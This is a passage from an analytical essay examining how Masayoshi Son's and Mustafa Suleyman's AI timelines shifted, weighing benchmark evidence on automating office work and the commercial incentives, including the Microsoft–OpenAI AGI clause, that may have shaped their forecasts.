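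In February, according to The Edge Singapore, an analyst at the bank BTIG estimated that OpenAI made up 30% of SoftBank's net asset value (the value of its holdings minus its net debt). BTIG disclosed that it expected to receive or seek investment banking fees from SoftBank, the kind of tie that Michaely and Womack studied. OpenAI's proportion of the total was probably lower by June, because net asset value had jumped from ¥40.1 trillion at the end of March to ¥74 trillion, and SoftBank calculated the June figure by updating the exchange rate and the prices of listed holdings such as the chip designer Arm. But Arm's price also depends on enthusiasm about AI, so Arm and OpenAI could easily lose value together.

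In his June 2026 letter, Son complained that the stock market valued SoftBank at only half its net assets. He set a target of ¥1 quadrillion for 2042, nearly 14 times the current figure, and repeated his aim of making SoftBank the world's leading "platform provider" for superintelligence. At the shareholder meeting he said, "I think it's blasphemy against AI if you say it's a bubble" (AsiaOne, *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son*, 2026). Shareholders had reason to ask about a bubble, because SoftBank's shares fell roughly 90% in the year after the dot-com peak of February 2000 (The Next Web, 2026).

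Three weeks later, he said the industry would need $5 trillion of investment a year and three terawatts of power in 2040, and he put that power at 1.8 times the world's current consumption (The Next Web, *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*). He also expected AI-related industries to account for about 20% of the world's GDP by then (Fortune, 2026). So in Son's forecasts, the need for capital keeps growing for at least 12 years after superintelligence arrives.

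### Does he believe it?

From the beginning, Son linked his forecast to raising money. "That's why I'm in a hurry – to aggregate the cash, to invest," he said in Barcelona, according to Newstalk's *The singularity is coming, says SoftBank CEO* (2017). He was raising the $100 billion Vision Fund at the time, as Pressman noted in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (2017). He may have been making a sales pitch or honestly explaining why he wanted to invest.

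The timing of Son's later forecasts doesn't settle whether he was responding to new evidence or selling. When he shortened his forecast to two or three years in October 2024, he was speaking to business customers, as Bloomberg (2024) reported. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, only weeks earlier, so he also had new evidence. The February 2025 forecast looks more like salesmanship. Son was launching an AI service that SoftBank and OpenAI would sell to large Japanese companies, and he told an audience of potential customers that they would be the first to get AGI. By his estimate in SoftBank (2025), the executives in the room represented about half of Japan's GDP.

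His bets are better evidence that he means it. Few people would borrow tens of billions of dollars for a story they had invented. In 2024 he told shareholders that he was "born to realize ASI" and that his earlier investments had been a warm-up (Daniel, 2024, *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*). But once SoftBank has made the bet, Son has even more reason to keep other people optimistic. He has also been sincerely and expensively wrong before. The Vision Fund lost $27 billion in one fiscal year and $32 billion in the next. Son was right that AI would make chips enormously valuable, but in 2019, two years after the Barcelona speech, the fund sold a 4.9% stake in Nvidia for $3.3 billion. By June 2024 that stake would have been worth about $160 billion.

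The claim that Son understated his forecast in 2024 is a partial defense, since salesmen are usually accused of exaggerating. But ten years was already bold, and a shorter forecast could have put lenders off, so understating it may have been good salesmanship. If the claim is true, he gave shareholders a date he didn't believe, and listeners can't know whether he is doing the same with 2028. The most likely explanation of the whole record is that he does expect superintelligence and adjusts the date to what he thinks his audience will accept.

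On October 4, 2026, Son warned an audience in Kyoto that superintelligence could be "super dangerous" if the wrong people controlled it, and he urged countries to trust each other enough to keep it in check. Bloomberg called the remark uncharacteristic, according to Constantin, but Son had told CNN in 2024 that superintelligence would be very dangerous without regulation. The Kyoto warning did little harm to SoftBank's interests because it was about who might control the technology. A call to slow it down would have hurt OpenAI much more. Anthropic had said in its analysis of recursive self-improvement that a collective slowdown "would likely be a good thing". nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026), published nine days after the Kyoto remarks, summarizes an interview in which Son argued the opposite, that AI development should go faster.

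## Mustafa Suleyman: from AGI in five to seven years to office work by 2028

In December 2024 Mustafa Suleyman expected AGI in five to seven years. By February 2026 he expected AI to automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months. His timeline had shortened, as Son's repeatedly has, but he was also forecasting something different. His AGI has to handle physical labor, while the later forecasts cover only work people do at a computer.

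| Occasion | What would arrive | Interval | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024, interview | Systems that "can really take action" | About 2 years | Mid-2026 |
| December 2024, The Verge | AGI, including physical labor | 5 to 7 years, perhaps 10 | 2029–2031, perhaps 2034 |
| Same interview | AI that could do most human knowledge work | 5 to 10 years | 2029–2034 |
| November 2025, interview with Marina Mogilko | Human-level performance at most tasks | Within 5 years | By 2030 |
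| December 2025, Bloomberg | An AI agent that can buy your Christmas presents | 1 year | December 2026 |
| February 2026, Financial Times | Most professional tasks at a computer "fully automated" | 12 to 18 months | February–August 2027 |
| June 2026, The Verge | Superintelligence | "Just around the corner" | None |
| December 2026, Fortune conference | AI better than people at "many, if not most" digital knowledge tasks | Likely 2027, "certainly" 2028 | 2027–2028 |

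### Two forecasts in one interview

Nilay Patel of The Verge asked Suleyman in December 2024 whether he agreed with OpenAI's Sam Altman that AGI was achievable on current hardware. According to Patel's transcript, *Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web browser*, Suleyman did not think it could be done on the GB200, then one of Nvidia's newest AI chips, but thought it would be plausible within two to five generations of chips. At 18 to 24 months per generation, that means three to ten years. His own guess was five to seven, though he added that the uncertainty made any categorical declaration feel "ungrounded".

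He had also said he didn't want to call AGI within two years highly probable. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO predicts AGI within 7 years* dropped the words "I don't want to say" from that sentence, which reversed its meaning.

Suleyman defined AGI as a general-purpose learning system that performs well in "all human-level training environments", and said that much of his skepticism came from robotics. A model that did every office job perfectly would still not meet this definition. The definition also makes his hardware claim hard to refute. Huang credited Grace Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200, when he declared that AGI had arrived, but nobody has shown that GPT-6 Astra can do the physical work that Suleyman's definition includes.

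In the same interview, Suleyman made a separate forecast that got much less attention. He said AI could likely perform most human knowledge work within five to 10 years, or between 2029 and 2034. This is the forecast to compare with what he said in 2026, and it shows that his date for office work did move closer, by between two and seven years.

Most of the change in Suleyman's forecast came late. The Singju Post has a transcript, dated November 14, 2025, in which he calls human-level performance at most tasks "quite likely in the next five years". Five years is an outer limit, so he may already have expected it sooner, but three months later he was talking about 18 months.

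### Tasks, jobs and the roomier forecast

In the Financial Times interview, Suleyman predicted that AI would reach human-level performance on most or all professional tasks. According to *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026), he said that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks people do sitting at a computer. His examples were law, accounting, marketing and project management.

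TechSpot turned this into a prediction that AI would replace most white-collar jobs. Patel read it much the same way when he interviewed Suleyman again in June. Suleyman objected, "I said tasks," according to the transcript of Decoder's *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*. A task is one component of a job, such as sending an email or preparing a presentation, and he thought automating these would leave people more time for judgment and creative work. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, called this a reversal.

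Suleyman is right about his wording, but the distinction should reassure office workers less than he implied. If a lawyer works 40 hours a week and AI takes over tasks that fill 30 of them, she can handle four times as many cases. Unless clients want four times as much legal work, her firm will need fewer lawyers, even though AI hasn't automated anyone's whole job.

At a Fortune conference on December 7, 2026, Suleyman said models would exceed human-level performance on "many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", likely in 2027 and certainly by 2028. Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*, called this slightly looser than the February forecast, because "most" had become "many, if not most" and the window now ran through 2028. The latest possible date was now 16 months later, at the end of 2028 instead of August 2027.

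Suleyman also dropped the words "fully automated", which may matter more, because automation requires employers to hand over the work. In other ways his new forecast is bolder. He now expects AI to beat people rather than match them, and he says "certainly", though two years earlier he found categorical declarations over the top.

His main evidence is the growth of computing power. He told Decoder that AI's scores improve in a "log-linear" way, meaning that each tenfold increase in computation raises them by about the same amount. At the Fortune event he said that training runs with 1,000 times today's computation were already "baked into the system". A thousandfold increase is three tenfold steps, so if each step added 10 points to a score, the total gain would be 30 points. That is a decent reason to expect further progress, but to predict a date you would also need to know when those runs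 will happen and what score corresponds to doing office work.

### How AI does on paid work

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is probably the best available check on the February claim. They gave AI agents real freelance projects that people had done for pay, and counted how often evaluators judged the AI's result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

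Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Its table gives about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier. If scores keep rising at anything like this pace, the best model will pass 50% well before Suleyman's deadline of August 2027.

A whole project is also a harder test than a single task. If a project had five equally hard steps that all had to go right, and failures were independent, a 41.3% success rate on projects would mean about 84% on each step. By that estimate, AI may already do most of the tasks in these projects as well as a professional. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but adjusting for the difference between projects and tasks still favors Suleyman's forecast.

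This doesn't mean that AI has automated the work. If a project takes a professional 20 hours and checking the AI's version takes two, the client needs two hours of checking every time, plus the full 20 hours of professional work in the 59% of cases where the AI fails. That averages nearly 14 hours of human work per project, so a model with a 41% success rate saves less than a third of the labor. With a 95% success rate, the average would fall to three hours. Freelance projects also end with something to deliver and grade, whereas much of a project manager's job is getting other people to agree.

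AI adoption was still limited when Suleyman made the claim. Angelo cites a 2025 Thomson Reuters report that found lawyers, accountants and auditors were trying AI on specific tasks such as document review, with marginal productivity gains. These findings are a poor guide to the models of 2027, but law firms and accountants reorganize more slowly than AI companies release models.

The February claim will probably come true by August 2027 if it means that AI can do most computer tasks as well as a professional, but probably not if it means that offices have stopped using people for most of those tasks. "Fully automated" sounds much more like the second meaning, which may be why Suleyman no longer says it.

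Michael Davis, a law researcher, made a different objection in a May 2026 article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). He argued that the tasks Suleyman has in mind are mostly routine, such as filling in spreadsheets and looking things up. Suleyman expects AI to diagnose patients and leave doctors to care for them, but Davis pointed out that caring for patients is the most fundamental part of a doctor's work. This is a good argument against counting all tasks as equally important. But routine tasks take up much of the working week, and a model that can complete four in ten freelance projects can do more than fill in spreadsheets. Davis also complained that AI executives rely on vague terms. This criticism of Suleyman is stronger, mostly because of how he uses the word "superintelligence".

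### Humanist superintelligence

In November 2025 Suleyman announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft and explained its purpose in the essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025). He wants very capable AI that serves people and stays under their control. It would tend to specialize in particular problems, unlike "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". He rejects the idea of a race to AGI and does not want to build a system to beat all humans at all tasks.

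His reason is safety. Suleyman writes that nobody he has met can give a reassuring explanation of how to control a system that keeps getting smarter. Because the system would keep changing, every lab and government would have to work forever to keep it safe. He thinks a system built for one field would be easier to contain.

Suleyman's favorite example is medicine, where he expects "medical superintelligence" in the next few years. He says it will bring "expert level performance" across the full range of diagnosis, as well as planning in clinics. But expert level is human level, and the essay defines superintelligence as going far beyond that. On hard diagnoses alone, Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, might already qualify, because it solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, on which human doctors reach about 20% at best. It is therefore hard to say what would make the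 forecast right or wrong.

Microsoft's plans are also less specialized than the essay suggests. One of the essay's three examples is an AI companion that helps people with learning, daily chores and creative work, which covers more than one field. In Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, Suleyman said Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement, although the essay says nobody knows how to contain a system that continually improves itself. In June 2026 he described Microsoft's first flagship reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, as "general-purpose".

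In December 2025, according to Dataconomy, he gave another definition of superintelligence, as AI that can learn any new task and perform better than all humans combined at all tasks. That is much closer to what the essay rejects than to what it proposes. When he told Decoder six months later that superintelligence was "just around the corner", he could have meant either. Patel asked for a definition, and Suleyman answered that there was "a lot of fluidity around these phrases" before moving on to computing power.

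He has promised to stop if things go wrong. Microsoft won't keep developing a system that could "run away from us", he said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025), but he named no test that would trigger the promise. The essay's argument for specialized systems is still plausible. It is also convenient for a company that sells to hospitals and large employers, which like caution, and that had only just entered the race he was rejecting. (His forecast about Christmas presents, from the same month, is more down-to-earth. He told Bloomberg (2025) that an AI agent would very likely be able to do the shopping by the following Christmas.)

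### What an AGI declaration would have cost Microsoft

Suleyman told Decoder that 493 of the 500 largest companies keep most of their data on Microsoft's systems. TechSpot reports that in the February interview he also spoke of "professional-grade AGI" and of Microsoft's hope that it would win a large share of the business market. So he was forecasting the automation of office work while advertising a product for it.

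But it was risky to advertise. Angelo notes that software stocks had fallen sharply the week before because investors feared that AI agents would replace office software. Microsoft charges for much of its software per employee, so it could lose sales if its customers needed fewer people.

Microsoft also depends heavily on OpenAI. It holds a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, according to a joint statement by the two companies (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). An analysis reported by Corden (2026) found that around 70% of Microsoft's AI business still depends entirely on OpenAI.

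Until October 2025, the contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI itself and capped the size of the models it could train, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) describe in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*. The contract also contained the "AGI clause", under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the idea back to 2019 in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. He quotes a report by The Information that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits.

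Microsoft therefore had good reason to want AGI to arrive late, and OpenAI to want it early. Patel noticed Altman's incentive in 2024, but the point applies equally to Suleyman. Both men gave answers that suited their own company's side of the contract, with Suleyman giving a later date than Altman and a definition of AGI that included physical labor.

The agreement of October 28, 2025 let Microsoft pursue AGI on its own or with others. It extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. But a declaration of AGI, once an independent panel of experts had verified it, would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

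The companies changed the terms again on April 27, 2026. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and OpenAI (2026) says these payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. If he is right, the clause ended less than five months before OpenAI's president welcomed everyone to "the AGI era". Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI could have cost Microsoft billions of dollars.

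The license may also explain why Microsoft isn't in more of a hurry, since a company that can use OpenAI's models until 2032 can let others pay for the lead. Suleyman said at the Fortune event that Microsoft was two or perhaps three months behind the frontier "deliberately", because being at the frontier costs so much. But he hadn't always described the gap as a choice. In November 2025 he told Axios that his team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, and in June 2026 he said that truly reaching the frontier would take time. Choosing to stay behind also suggests that he doesn't expect AI to start improving itself explosively soon, because a three-month delay could then be a serious disadvantage.

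### Did the contract change his dates?

A cynic could say that Suleyman's forecasts changed to suit Microsoft's interests. While the contract kept Microsoft from competing, he said that AI might do most knowledge work in five to 10 years. Four months after that restriction ended, he shortened the estimate to 18 months.

The details don't fit that story well. In June 2024, he already said that systems able to "really take action" were about two years away, according to Digital Trends. Microsoft could sell products based on OpenAI's models throughout, so a near date would have helped it sell Copilot in 2024 as well. In the November 2025 transcript, which appeared after the new contract, he still said five years, although he may have recorded the interview earlier. His latest forecast is looser than the one before it, even though Microsoft announced seven new models of its own in between.

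Microsoft was interested in competing months before the new contract freed it to do so, so the contract isn't a clear dividing line either. Suleyman told Decoder that the company decided in early 2025 to build its own frontier models and negotiated the new terms with that in mind.

Meanwhile the models got much better. In June 2026 Suleyman said that AI had reached human parity on many coding tasks within the previous six months, which covers the period when his forecast shortened most. A forecaster with no commercial interest would have moved his dates closer too. Commercial interest and better models would both have shortened his forecast at about the same time, so we can't tell from the dates alone which was responsible, and it may well have been both.

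Suleyman's change of emphasis between audiences is a little more revealing. He told readers of a business newspaper that AI would fully automate most of a lawyer's tasks within 18 months. Four months later, when Patel pressed him about public anger at AI, he said it would remove drudgery and that jobs need not disappear. Patel asked whether the political pushback had changed how he talked about AI. Suleyman said his beliefs hadn't changed, and pointed to a book he had written three years earlier about the technology's dangers. That may be true, and he said "tasks" both times, but he explained what he meant by it only after people had taken the forecast as a threat to their jobs.
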